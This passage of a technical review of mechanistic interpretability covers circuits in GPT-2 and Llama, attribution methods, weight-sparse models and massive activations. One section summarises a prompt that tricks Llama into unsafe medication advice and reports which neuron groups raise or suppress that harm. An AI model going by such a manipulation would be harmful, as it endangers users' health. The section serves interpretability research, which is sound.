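A neuron that a probe selects may have little to do with how the model behaves. Calling a small set of units a circuit makes a stronger claim, that the units work together to produce a behavior. Researchers test this by removing everything else and checking whether the behavior remains. The units can be attention heads, which are few enough to study one by one, or neurons, which are so numerous that they need an automatic search.

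### Finding the indirect object with 26 heads

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out by hand how GPT-2 small finishes the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. On test sentences built from 15 templates, the model scored the correct name above the other name 99.3% of the time, and the score difference averaged 3.56.

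To find the heads responsible, they used path patching, a narrower form of activation patching. They computed each head's output on a version of the sentence with three unrelated names, then fed that output only into the direct routes from the head to a chosen target, without letting it change any other head along the way. The first target was the final scores. They then made the heads with the largest direct effect on the scores the new target and worked backwards through the model.

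The circuit they arrived at has 26 of the model's 144 heads. On the example sentence, it works roughly like this:

1. At the second "John", some heads attend back to the first "John" and write into the stream that the name is a repeat, and where it first appeared. Others reach the same result indirectly, through heads that have marked the token after the first "John".
2. At the last token, four "S-inhibition" heads (S for subject) pick up this signal from the second "John". They change the queries of the heads in step 3, so that those heads attend less to "John".
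3. Three "name mover" heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and raise its score.

Nine heads belong to step 1. The circuit also includes two heads that lower the score of the correct name and eight backup heads. The researchers found the backups when they removed all three name movers and the score difference fell by only 5%, because other heads did the copying instead. This was an early case of the compensation described above.

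If the model finds the answer by ruling out repeated names, then repeating "Mary" as well should cause more errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the error rate from 0.7% to 23.4%, while an extra mention of "John" lowered it to 0.4%. The researchers admit that someone could have thought of this test without knowing about the circuit.

### How well the circuit holds up

To check the circuit as a whole, Wang and colleagues fixed every head outside it at its average output on sentences with unrelated names. The score difference was within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, so the circuit achieved 87% of the original performance. But a simpler circuit, without the backups and the two heads that lower the score, came within 0.1 of the full model. A circuit can therefore match the model's performance without including everything the model uses.

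A stricter test was to remove the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and check whether the two still agreed. They agreed after the removal of random heads or a whole class of heads, but a search for the set of heads that would cause the largest disagreement found gaps of up to 3.09. The model must therefore have ways of doing the task that the 26-head circuit leaves out.

The circuit also leaves out the MLP blocks, which kept running throughout. Wang and colleagues found that the model could usually lose any one MLP block after the first layer and still do the task, but could not lose all of them. *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* (Faumi, 2026) reports that removing the 30% of MLP neurons ranked lowest by weight size left all 26 heads in place, but the name movers then favored the wrong name, and accuracy fell to 17.7%. Perplexity,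 a general measure of prediction quality, was a poor indicator of this failure. It was 74.6 for this model and 140.1 for one that had lost random heads.

Faumi uses the 26 heads as "ground truth", which is common but generous given the results of the stricter test. The circuit is also too well known to be a clean test for automated researchers, because an AI agent that gives the right answer may be remembering it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) prints an answer in which GPT-5 describes the name movers and S-inhibition heads and attributes its list of heads to published work and tutorials.

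### Defining faithfulness and completeness

A researcher can inspect every candidate head, but the usual approach with neurons is to score all of them, keep the highest-scoring ones, and test whether those are enough. Arora and colleagues did this in Llama 3.1 8B, where they produced a short list of neurons by scoring every neuron at every token position.

They judged each circuit $C$ by two numbers. Let $\bar m(C)$ be the average score difference between the right and wrong answers when every candidate unit outside $C$ is held at its mean activation. $M$ is the full set of units, and $\varnothing$ is the empty circuit, with every unit held at its mean. Then

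$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\bar m(C) - \bar m(\varnothing)}{\bar m(M) - \bar m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{\bar m(M \setminus C) - \bar m(\varnothing)}{\bar m(M) - \bar m(\varnothing)}$$

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0. Suppose the score difference is 4 in the full model and 0 with everything ablated. If the circuit alone gives 3.6, its faithfulness is 0.9. If the model without the circuit gives 0.4, the completeness is 0.1, so the rest of the model produces little of the behavior.

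Measuring completeness reveals some redundancy. If either of two separate mechanisms in a model can produce the answer, a circuit with only one of them has a faithfulness of 1. But removing that circuit leaves the other mechanism working, so its completeness is also 1, as poor a score as removing nothing would give. This test is weaker than Wang and colleagues' search for the most damaging set of heads, because it removes only the circuit as a whole.

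### Integrated gradients

Attribution patching estimates a neuron's effect from the gradient at a single point, which fails when the response is flat there. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over the whole path between two activations. If a neuron's activation is $s$ on the original prompt and $s'$ on the contrasting one, its score is

$$\text{IG} = (s - s')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial m}{\partial s}\bigg|_{s' + \alpha(s - s')} d\alpha \;\approx\; (s - s')\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\partial m}{\partial s}\bigg|_{s' + \frac{i}{n}(s - s')}$$

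In the earlier example of saturated attention, where the preferred token's lead fell from 8 to −2, the gradient missed almost all of the 0.88 change in the attention weight. Integrated gradients, with ten steps from −2 to 8, estimates the change at about 0.82 because several of the steps fall where the curve is steep.

If a single neuron moved along this path while everything before it stayed fixed, the integral would give its exact patching effect. Arora and colleagues used ten backward passes, far too few to move each neuron separately, so many neurons move together and the score is an estimate.

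### RelP and the half rule

RelP needs only one backward pass. It runs the model as usual and then computes the gradient as if three nonlinear steps were simple multiplications by constants:

- In the normalisation, RelP freezes the number that divides the stream at its value on the current prompt.
- In a gated neuron, $\text{Swish}(y)$ equals $y\,\sigma(y)$ with $\sigma(y) = 1/(1+e^{-y})$. RelP freezes $\sigma(y)$ and treats only the remaining $y$ as variable.
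- In an attention head, RelP freezes the attention weights, so only the values that the head averages can vary.

The score is again $(s - s')$ times the gradient, but the gradient comes from this simplified model. The resulting circuit is tested on the original model.

Gated neurons need one more correction. After freezing, a gated neuron's activation is $c\,(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot z)(w_{\text{in}} \cdot z)$, where $c$ is constant and $z$ is the normalised stream. Both factors depend on $z$, so multiplying the input by the gradient counts the activation twice:

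$$z \cdot \nabla_z \big[c\,(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot z)(w_{\text{in}} \cdot z)\big] = 2c\,(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot z)(w_{\text{in}} \cdot z)$$

Suppose the two factors are 3 and 2, so $c = \sigma(3) \approx 0.95$ and the activation is about 5.7. The paths through the two factors each get a score of 5.7, for a total of 11.4. The half rule divides the gradient by two wherever two such factors multiply, which brings the total back to 5.7. Without it, a path's score would double at every gated MLP block, so the score of a path through five blocks would be 32 times too large.

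Freezing the attention weights has a cost. RelP gives a unit no credit for changing where a head attends, which is how the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small work. In practice, this may matter less than one would expect. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) includes the indirect object task, and it scores a method by how closely circuits of every size match the full model:

$$\text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \big|1 - \text{faithfulness}(C_k)\big|\,dk$$

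Here $C_k$ keeps a fraction $k$ of the connections between heads and MLP blocks, and lower scores are better. Arora and colleagues report that the best version of RelP scored 0.01 on this task in Llama 3.1, compared with 0.74 for a random ranking. Three other methods also scored 0.01, so the task no longer separates the best methods. The benchmark doesn't test whether a method finds the same heads a human would.

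### About 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement

In their main test, Arora and colleagues used four kinds of sentence in which a verb must agree with its subject, such as "The athlete that the managers like". For each kind, they scored the neurons on 300 pairs of prompts that differed in whether the subject was singular or plural, kept the highest-scoring neurons, and evaluated the circuit on 40 new pairs.

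With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. "The secretaries near the cars" has six token positions, including a start marker, so the search covered 6 × 458,752 = 2,752,512 nodes and kept about one in 14,000.

Each of the 200 nodes is a neuron at one token, so the same neuron can be counted more than once. Neuron 12056 in layer 19, which responds negatively to plural subjects in English, counts three times because it is among the top-scoring nodes at "secretaries", "near" and "cars". At "secretaries" and "near", most of the important neurons were in the middle layers and tracked whether the noun was singular or plural. At "cars", where the model has to choose the verb, the highest-scoring neurons were in the last few layers.

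The size of the circuit researchers find depends heavily on where they measure an MLP block. Earlier work had often treated the block's output, the 4,096 numbers it adds to the residual stream, as its "neurons". Arora and colleagues found that circuits of neurons measured before the projection back to the stream were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output coordinates, even though there are 3.5 times as many neurons to choose from. They suggest this is because neurons form a privileged basis and output coordinates don't. Even if a single neuron performs the whole computation, it writes to many output coordinates, so a circuit made of those coordinates has to include many of them.

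With integrated gradients, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features, but RelP removed this difference. The SAEs had eight features per hidden dimension, and their circuits could include the reconstruction error as a node. The pattern was similar in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. It also held in Llama when the researchers scored neurons on single prompts instead of matched pairs, using zero as the contrasting activation.

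The small circuits have few nodes but many connections. When Arora and colleagues started from the top 1,000 neurons and removed connections between them, they needed roughly 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness. Their circuits contain no attention heads, but the heads keep running and carry information between the chosen neurons, much as the MLP blocks kept running in Wang and colleagues' circuit of heads.

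### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

Arora and colleagues also traced how the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Lindsey and colleagues (2025) had studied the same question in a Claude model, using learned features instead of neurons, and found that the model first identifies the state and then recalls its capital.

In the Llama search, the researchers scored every neuron by how much it contributed to the sum of the model's five highest output scores, and kept the 257 that contributed at least 0.5%. They then read automatically generated descriptions of these neurons, picked 23 with clear meanings, and sorted them into six groups: "capital" (6 neurons), "state" (6), "Dallas" (2), "Texas" (2), "say a capital" (4) and "say Austin" (3).

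Multiplying a group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4 changed the model's top answer in the expected way for five of the groups. Suppressing the "Texas" neurons, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states. The exception was the "state" group, which never changed the top answer. Its neurons have suitable descriptions and high attribution scores, but this test gives no evidence that they do what the group's label describes.

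Changing the activation of a single neuron in the "say a capital" group, number 8079 in layer 23, could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 questions of this kind, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". This is better evidence than the Dallas example, because it covers many prompts and doesn't depend on how the researchers grouped the neurons.

Arora and colleagues call it striking that the six groups match the steps Lindsey and colleagues had reported. But some of the match comes from the selection, because Arora and colleagues already knew which steps to look for and chose the 23 of 257 neurons that had meaningful descriptions. The other 234 met the same threshold and remain unexplained. The steering results are more convincing than the grouping because the steering tests could have failed, as they did for the "state" group.

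The researchers also excluded 12 neurons by hand before interpreting the circuits. These neurons, each in a different layer, appeared in the circuit for every dataset and at many token positions. The researchers judged that neurons that are always active carry no useful information about any particular task. Excluding them is sensible when explaining how Dallas leads to Austin, but the published circuit then lacks high-scoring units that the model may need.

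A different way of choosing neurons worked well for arithmetic. The researchers gave the model all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99 and looked for neurons whose attribution scores tracked a known property of the answer. For each last digit, they found a neuron whose score separated that digit from the rest with an AUROC of at least 0.9, or at most 0.1 if the score was lower for that digit. They also found a neuron whose score tracked whether the sum was odd or even. This method doesn't require reading descriptions, but it only finds neurons that track properties someone has thought to label.

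### What ADAG automates

Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably full circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret. Their follow-up, *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), automates the two steps they had done by hand, grouping the neurons and describing the groups.

Descriptions of a neuron usually rely on the passages that activate it most and on the tokens it promotes directly. The team found that this misses distant influences. In Llama 3.1 8B, the eight preceding tokens explained a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers. ADAG instead describes a neuron with activation $s$ by two lists of numbers for each prompt:

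$$\text{input}_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial s}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \text{output}_j = s\,\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial s}$$

where $x_i$ is the embedding of token $i$ and $y_j$ is the score of possible answer $j$. The first list shows which tokens activated the neuron, and the second shows which answers it raised or lowered.

To compare two neurons, ADAG computes the cosine between their input lists and the cosine between their output lists, replaces negative values with zero, and takes the harmonic mean. Cosines of 0.9 and 0.1 give a score of 0.18, whereas their ordinary average is 0.5. A clustering algorithm then uses these scores to sort the neurons into a number of groups that the researchers choose. This separates neurons that respond to the same words but push the answer in opposite directions.

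One language model then writes descriptions of each group, and another tries to predict the group's numbers from them. On the eight groups the team had made by hand for the Dallas question, the automatic descriptions of inputs scored 0.774, about the same as an expert's 0.779. The automatic descriptions of outputs scored 0.812, higher than the expert's 0.648. The comparison somewhat favors the automatic method, since it kept the best of 20 attempts and a language model did the scoring.

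On the Dallas question, with 64 groups, the model normally gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Setting a group labelled "Dallas Texas" to zero lowered this to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Removing a group related to capital cities instead made "Texas" the top answer. Most groups had little effect when removed individually.

The team also applied ADAG to a prompt that tricks the model into giving dangerous medical advice. The user complains about earlier "ridiculous" advice, says they have five pills left over, and is in a hurry. By the team's measure, the model gave harmful advice in 28% of its answers. They then removed or doubled each of several groups and collected 50 answers each time.

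| Label given by ADAG | Neurons | Harmful answers when removed | Harmful answers when doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 13 | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 23 | 12% | 90% |
| Urgent medication reminders | 51 | 0% | 52% |
| Medication safety deflection | 23 | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 38 | 56% | 38% |

The first two groups behave as their labels suggest, and they show that a few dozen neurons can largely determine whether this trick works. The last two do the opposite of what their labels suggest. Removing the "medication safety deflection" neurons should have made harmful advice more common, but it eliminated such advice. Removing the "unsafe pill advice framing" neurons should have made harmful advice rarer, but it doubled the rate. An automatic label, like a human one, is therefore a hypothesis that still needs to be tested by intervention.

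### Training a model with mostly zero weights

Researchers can force a model to form small circuits during training, instead of searching for them in an ordinary model. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (a different group from the one that reported H-neurons) did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

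Each neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few hidden dimensions. The individual dimensions also matter in a way they don't in an ordinary model, because rotating the residual stream would mix the coordinates and fill in most of the zeros in the weights.

To find the circuit for a task, Gao and colleagues gave every unit a switch and trained the switches to keep as few units as possible while the model still solved the task. Switched-off units stayed at their average activation. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues also treat the search as an optimisation problem. They argue that other automated methods rely on slow searches or inaccurate approximations.

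On 20 simple tasks, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. One task was to close a string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections:

1. In the first MLP block, one neuron is active at either type of opening quotation mark. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
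2. Ten layers later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key, so the last token attends to the opening mark.
3. The head uses the second neuron's signal as its value. This copies the type of mark to the last token, and the model outputs the matching one.

A second circuit determines whether a list closes with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the text so far, which suggests that a long list should dilute the signal and cause mistakes. Gao and colleagues found these mistakes in the full model, with nothing removed, and in ordinary models of similar ability. Predicting a new failure in the full model is a harder test of a circuit than reproducing the answers it was fitted to.

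For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. A larger model improves both, but sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues say that sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models, and that they are still difficult to keep interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Each circuit also took about a day of a researcher's time, and the three that the team interpreted in detail were ones that looked simple.

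The researchers also tried to use a sparse model to explain an ordinary one. They trained the two together, with linear maps that translate between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model's activations, the ordinary model became much more likely to output the other mark. A similar test on a different task had a weaker effect, and they describe these results as preliminary.

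Other work supports the idea that training with sparse weights makes a model easier to interpret. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models can be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in ordinary models. Removing weights after training may not have the same benefit. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) found that pruning a vision transformer made its weights more modular but its circuits slightly larger.

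### Small circuits that may not be the model's own

The February 2026 post *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* challenged the method Gao and colleagues use to extract circuits. Its author trained similar models on simple stories and confirmed that the sparse ones usually had smaller circuits, and that these looked interpretable. But several tests suggested that the circuits did not reflect what the full model was doing.

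One test of a circuit-finding method used a nonsense task. After a phrase such as "when Leo went home,", the circuit had to output "is" for a male name and "when" for a female one, which no model would have learned from ordinary stories. The method still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time, compared with about 10 nodes for the real task of choosing "he" or "she". The nonsense circuit's larger size is a little reassuring, but the method can't be trusted to find only real circuits if it can find one for a behavior the model doesn't have.

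Units also changed roles when the rest of the model was removed. One head attended strongly to the name in the full model but equally to all tokens in the extracted circuit. This worked only because the remaining units were barely active on tokens other than names. Another unit was positive for male names in the full model and negative for female names in the circuit.

The most worrying result came from testing the circuits on new prompts where both names had the same gender. In sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the next word should be "him", referring to Leo. The extraction runs used only pairs of names with opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second. On the same-gender prompts, the full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 0.81, so it can't have been relying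 on the second rule. Yet many of the 77 extraction runs that solved the original task produced circuits that gave the correct pronoun a probability close to zero on these prompts.

Normalisation explains part of the problem. As in self-repair, it magnifies whatever is left after an ablation, so a few units with weak effects can appear sufficient. Holding the normalisation at its original scale made the circuits much larger. Similarly, the pruned models in *Sparse but Not Simpler* appeared to have far simpler circuits until the normalisation was held fixed. But in the February post, holding it fixed improved performance on same-gender names in a larger model and worsened it in a smaller one.

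As the author says, these results count against the extraction method more than against sparse training. They also don't transfer directly to the original circuits, because the author replaced removed units with zero, while Gao and colleagues used averages. The author chose zero because it gave smaller circuits, but later suspected that averages would have been more faithful, though they would have required about 100 nodes for the "he" or "she" task. Gao and colleagues had written that averages are an imperfect test of faithfulness. Their bracket circuit has the strongest support, because they used it to correctly predict mistakes in the full model.

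In replies to the post, one commenter warned that the effects of units left out of a circuit can cancel each other. The commenter had seen similar problems in other work and suspected, without having checked, that they affect recent research on neurons too. If a circuit leaves out three neurons that each raise the right answer's score by 1 and three that each lower it by 1, ablating all six changes nothing and the circuit looks faithful. Ablating only the first three, however, lowers the score by 3. Such cancellation can also mislead a coarse-to-fine search. The commenter proposes letting an adversary choose which of the left-out units to ablate, so as to do the most damage. The adversary needs limits, such as having to make the same choice for a whole batch of prompts, or it can break a good circuit by exploiting noise.

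Arora and colleagues' neuron circuits are probably less prone to this problem. They rank neurons by attribution score instead of training the selection to perform well with everything else removed, and according to the post, this should make such circuits more faithful. But their faithfulness measure always ablates all the left-out neurons together, so it can't rule out cancellation. Their 40 test pairs also come from the same templates as the 300 they used to choose the neurons, so a circuit that had learned the wrong rule for those templates would still pass.

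## Switching off each hidden dimension in turn

Hidden dimensions, unlike the neurons of a large model, are few enough to remove one at a time. Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, has 2,304, counting each dimension once across all layers. Roh and colleagues removed each in turn. Most removals changed little, but a few severely damaged the model. Much of the reason is probably that, as researchers already knew, a few hidden dimensions in a transformer hold values hundreds or thousands of times larger than the rest.

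### Very large values in a few dimensions

In 2022, Dettmers and colleagues reported outlier dimensions, which are hidden dimensions whose values are large at many tokens and in many layers. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) searched for them in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, using a version of the original test. To qualify, a dimension must have values above 6 in more than a quarter of the layers and at more than 6% of the tokens, in more than 90 of 100 texts. They found 10 outlier dimensions in Llama 2 7B and 25 in Llama 2 13B.

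They also described a rarer and more extreme case, the massive activation, which is a very large value at a single token. To qualify, a value must be above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. In one layer of Llama 2 7B, the four largest values were 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477, and the median was 0.2. This model's massive activations appear in only two hidden dimensions, 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. In Mixtral 8x7B the largest value was 7,100, and some massive activations appeared at words such as "and" and "of". None of the outlier dimensions in the two Llama models held massive activations, so "outlier dimension" and "massive activation" aren't interchangeable terms.

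Massive activations barely change from one text to another. The largest one in Llama 2 7B averaged 2,557 over 100 texts, with a standard deviation of 141. To find out whether the models need them, Sun, Chen and colleagues changed them in the layer where they first appear and measured average accuracy on five sets of questions:

| Massive activations | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 68.95% | 71.94% |
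| Set to zero | 36.75% | 37.50% |
| Set to their average | 68.94% | 71.92% |

Setting the same number of median-sized values to zero did no harm. They concluded that massive activations act as biases, constants that the model needs but that carry no information about the text.

### What the constants do

The leading explanation involves attention sinks, which are tokens that attract a large share of attention regardless of their meaning. A head's attention weights must add up to one, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no token holds useful information for that head. Sun, Chen and colleagues suggested that massive activations provide a place for this weight. When they trained models with an explicit bias in the attention blocks, the massive activations did not develop.

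More recently, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how the values arise in Llama 2 7B:

1. The first token can attend only to itself, so the early attention blocks apply the same linear map to it in every text. This turns almost any first token towards one particular direction $s$.
2. An early MLP block amplifies that direction. Some of its gated neurons multiply two numbers that both measure how well the normalised stream $z$ matches $s$, so the block adds roughly $c_k (s \cdot z)^2$ to hidden dimension $k$. The constant $c_k$ is very large for only a few dimensions.
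3. Later blocks add little to those dimensions, so the values persist until a block near the end writes their opposite.
4. In between, normalisation divides the token's vector by its enormous size. This leaves nearly the same vector in every text, and so nearly the same key for each head. Some heads attend to that key by default.

Qwen3 8B shows the same pattern. The MLP block of layer 7 creates the massive activations, and the MLP blocks of the last two layers, 35 and 36, cancel them. Almost every token in the vocabulary (99.93%) produces a massive activation when it comes first in the input.

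Researchers still dispute the details. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also traces the values to one layer's normalisation and weights. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that an earlier explanation holds for only a few models and proposes a different mechanism in the MLP block.

A model can work well without massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each. In the standard design, the largest activation was 3,818 and perplexity was 10.1. When they replaced normalisation with a function that treats each coordinate separately, the largest activation was 153 and perplexity was 10.0. That model also had more attention sinks than the standard one, so sinks can form without massive activations. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes a training change that also suppressed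 the massive activations but left the sinks.

In existing models, the connection between the two also varies. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) held the three dimensions with the largest values at a fixed level throughout each of three models:

| Model | Loss before | Loss after | Share of attention on the first token, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
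| GPT-2 | 3.8 | 8.3 | 0.547 | 0.550 |
| Pythia-410M | 3.4 | 9.2 | 0.640 | 0.713 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.2 | 14.1 | 0.675 | 0.049 |

Doing the same to random dimensions raised the loss by at most 0.18. The intervention badly damaged all three models, but it destroyed the attention sink only in Llama, so the damage to GPT-2 and Pythia must have another cause. The paper attributes the difference to the type of normalisation and position encoding. That is a reasonable guess, but three models and eight text sequences are too few to establish it.

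Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, argue instead that large values push a network's internal states away from the points where its neurons switch on or off, so that small changes to the input have less effect. Setting the six largest values in Pythia-160M to zero cut accuracy from 41.2% to 21.1%, while setting six random values to zero made almost no difference. The share of predictions that survived a small, deliberate disturbance fell from 6.6% to 1.0%. This supports their explanation only weakly, because a model that has lost half its accuracy may be fragile for many reasons. They also found massive activations in image networks that are not transformers, which attention alone can't explain.

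### Removing every dimension

Roh and colleagues tested instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 8B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They took 100 questions from each subject and kept 50 of them to measure accuracy. They set each hidden dimension to zero in turn, at every token and in every layer except the input embeddings, and ran the model on those 50 questions.

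They then ranked the dimensions separately for each subject by how much removing each one lowered accuracy. "Rank 1" in the table is the accuracy after removing each subject's top-ranked dimension, averaged over the 57 subjects.

| Dimension removed | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.53% | 73.30% |
| Rank 1 | 41.97% | 21.97% |
| Rank 2 | 46.81% | 38.67% |
| Rank 5 | 50.71% | 63.44% |
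| Rank 10 | 52.39% | 68.98% |
| Rank 100 | 54.25% | 71.97% |

Guessing among four options gives 25% accuracy, so switching off one dimension out of 4,096 can leave Qwen no better than chance. By rank 100, the loss was 1.33 points. In Gemma, the average loss was 4 points or more at 12 ranks, and accuracy stayed the same or rose at about 900 ranks.

For Gemma, the scan required

$$2{,}304 \times 57 \times 50 = 6{,}566{,}400$$

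model runs, and the same scan of Qwen takes about 11.7 million. Removing each dimension from one layer at a time would multiply Gemma's total by its 26 layers, to about 171 million. The extra runs could show at what depth a dimension matters, and they could separate different uses of the same coordinate in different layers. They would reveal less about massive activations. Once a value has gone, the middle layers don't restore it, so removing it anywhere between layers 7 and 35 of Qwen should have much the same effect on the layers that follow.

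### How much luck adds to the worst results

With 50 questions per subject, each answer is worth 2 points. When thousands of dimensions are switched off in turn and tested on so few questions, the largest drop in score tends to reflect chance as well as a real effect.

A rough calculation, which does not come from the paper, gives an idea of the size of this effect. Suppose that no dimension matters, but that removing any one of them changes one answer in 50 on average, and that the change is as likely to help as to hurt. If the two kinds of change follow independent Poisson distributions with a mean of 0.5 each, the probability of a net loss of four answers or more is about 0.00112. Since

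$$2{,}304 \times 0.00112 \approx 2.6,$$

two or three dimensions in every subject would seem to cost 8 points or more, although none of them does anything.

The real noise in Gemma is probably smaller than assumed. Under those assumptions, about 600 dimensions per subject would also gain at least 2 points, but Roh and colleagues report only 38 ranks with an average gain that large. If the assumed noise is reduced to match that number, the largest drop expected by chance falls to about 2.5 points. Chance alone therefore can't produce an average drop of 14.56 points in Gemma, let alone one of 51.33 in Qwen.

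Chance can still exaggerate real damage, because removing a dimension that matters changes many answers. Suppose removing any one of three dimensions truly lowers accuracy by 10 percentage points, by spoiling seven answers in every 50 and correcting two. The measured drop would vary by about 6 points from one set of 50 questions to another. If the sampling errors were independent, the largest of the three measured drops would be about 15 points on average.

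A fairer estimate chooses the dimensions without looking at the answers that measure the damage. Roh and colleagues also did this, for a different purpose. They used the other 50 questions in each subject to rank dimensions by the size of their values, and then measured the accuracy lost by removing them. The table compares the two rankings, in percentage points lost:

| Rank | Gemma, ranked by damage | Gemma, ranked by size | Qwen, ranked by damage | Qwen, ranked by size |
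|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.56 | 11.40 | 51.33 | 37.55 |
| 2 | 9.72 | 5.23 | 34.63 | 49.91 |
| 5 | 5.82 | 3.37 | 9.86 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 4.14 | 3.37 | 4.32 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 2.28 | 0.60 | 1.33 | 0.73 |

The largest effects are clearly real. In Gemma, switching off the top dimension by size still lowered performance by 11.40 points. The 3-point gap between the rankings is due partly to luck and partly to the fact that the largest dimension is not always the most important. In Qwen, the damage is concentrated in about two dimensions.

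The Qwen figures also contain an inconsistency. In any subject, the two most damaging dimensions must together do at least as much damage as any other two. Yet the total loss was 85.96 points for the top two by damage and 87.46 for the top two by size. Some condition must have differed between the two sets of runs. The discrepancy is too small to affect the main result, but it is a reason not to give much weight to differences of a point or two.

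### Why damage doesn't locate the computation

Sun, Chen and colleagues' experiment is evidence against the idea that Qwen's ability to answer questions resides in those two dimensions. Setting the massive activations in Llama 2 to zero ruined the model, but setting them to their average did no harm, although this removed any information they might have carried about the text. The model needed these activations only as a constant that let it function, whatever the text.

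Roh and colleagues set dimensions only to zero, so their scan can't distinguish a dimension that holds information from one that holds a necessary constant. Repeating the scan with each dimension set to its average value would help, provided that the start of the text had its own average. In Gemma, dimension 334 is about 2,044 at the marker that begins every text and at most about 326 at other tokens in the examples they print, so a single average for all tokens would remove most of the value at the start.

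Removing dimension 334 also changes the other coordinates, because normalisation rescales the vector according to its length. At the starting marker, dimension 535 reaches 932. If these two dimensions account for most of the vector's length, removing dimension 334 shortens the vector from about 2,246 to 932, and the next block receives all the remaining coordinates at 2.4 times their usual size. Any head or neuron that reads from that token then gets the wrong input, whatever it computes.

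The result also depends on the coordinates. A rotated copy of Qwen could spread a massive value almost evenly over all 4,096 dimensions, and the same scan would then find no critical dimension.

Roh and colleagues ran a control to measure how much of the damage is specific to a subject. They compared removing a dimension that ranked fifth by size for the test's subject with removing one that ranked fifth for another subject chosen at random.

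| Rank by size | Points lost, dimension from the same subject | Points lost, dimension from another subject |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.37 | 1.89 |
| 10 | 3.37 | 1.75 |
| 20 | 1.09 | 0.21 |

The averages cover 2,850 questions, so there is probably some real specialisation, of about 1 to 1.5 points. The comparison excludes the top-ranked dimension. Dimension 334 ranks first in all four subjects the paper examines in detail (mathematics, biology, chemistry and computer science), so the largest drops mostly reflect general damage rather than the loss of one subject's knowledge.

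### Finding critical dimensions by their size

Ranking dimensions by size needs no removals. Let $\bar{x}_j(l,n)$ be the average value of hidden dimension $j$ over all the tokens of prompt $n$ in layer $l$. With $L$ layers and $N$ prompts, the score is

$$\text{score}_j = \frac{1}{LN}\sum_{l,\,n} |\bar{x}_j(l,n)|$$

The method ignores the sign of each prompt's average, but positive and negative values within a prompt can still cancel. One run per prompt gives scores for every dimension, so 57 subjects with 50 prompts each need only 2,850 runs.

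Roh and colleagues kept the 100 highest-scoring dimensions in each subject and compared them with the results of the full scan. On average, these 100 included 89.39% of the ten dimensions most damaging to switch off, whereas 100 chosen at random from Gemma's 2,304 would include about 4%. The highest-scoring 100 also included 94.91% of the top five and 78.88% of the top 20. Some of the missed dimensions may have entered the top ten by chance, in which case the 89.39% figure understates how well the score finds damaging dimensions.

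The score narrows the search, but most of the 100 candidates have little effect. Removing each candidate in every subject would take 285,000 more runs, and the total would still be less than 5% of the full scan. This shortcut relies on important dimensions having large values. If later layers depend on a dimension with small values, it would never become a candidate, and only a full scan would find it.

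Massive activations also inflate the score. In a prompt of 150 tokens, the single value of 932 in dimension 535 adds about 6 to that dimension's average, while the average score over all dimensions in high school biology is 1.17. A dimension can therefore rank near the top because of one token that every text shares. The same large values can distort the results of methods that compare activity between two kinds of input.

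### What individual dimensions respond to

Roh and colleagues argue that the critical dimensions are more than constants. For each one, they listed the tokens with the highest values, averaged over layers. In Gemma, they describe these patterns:

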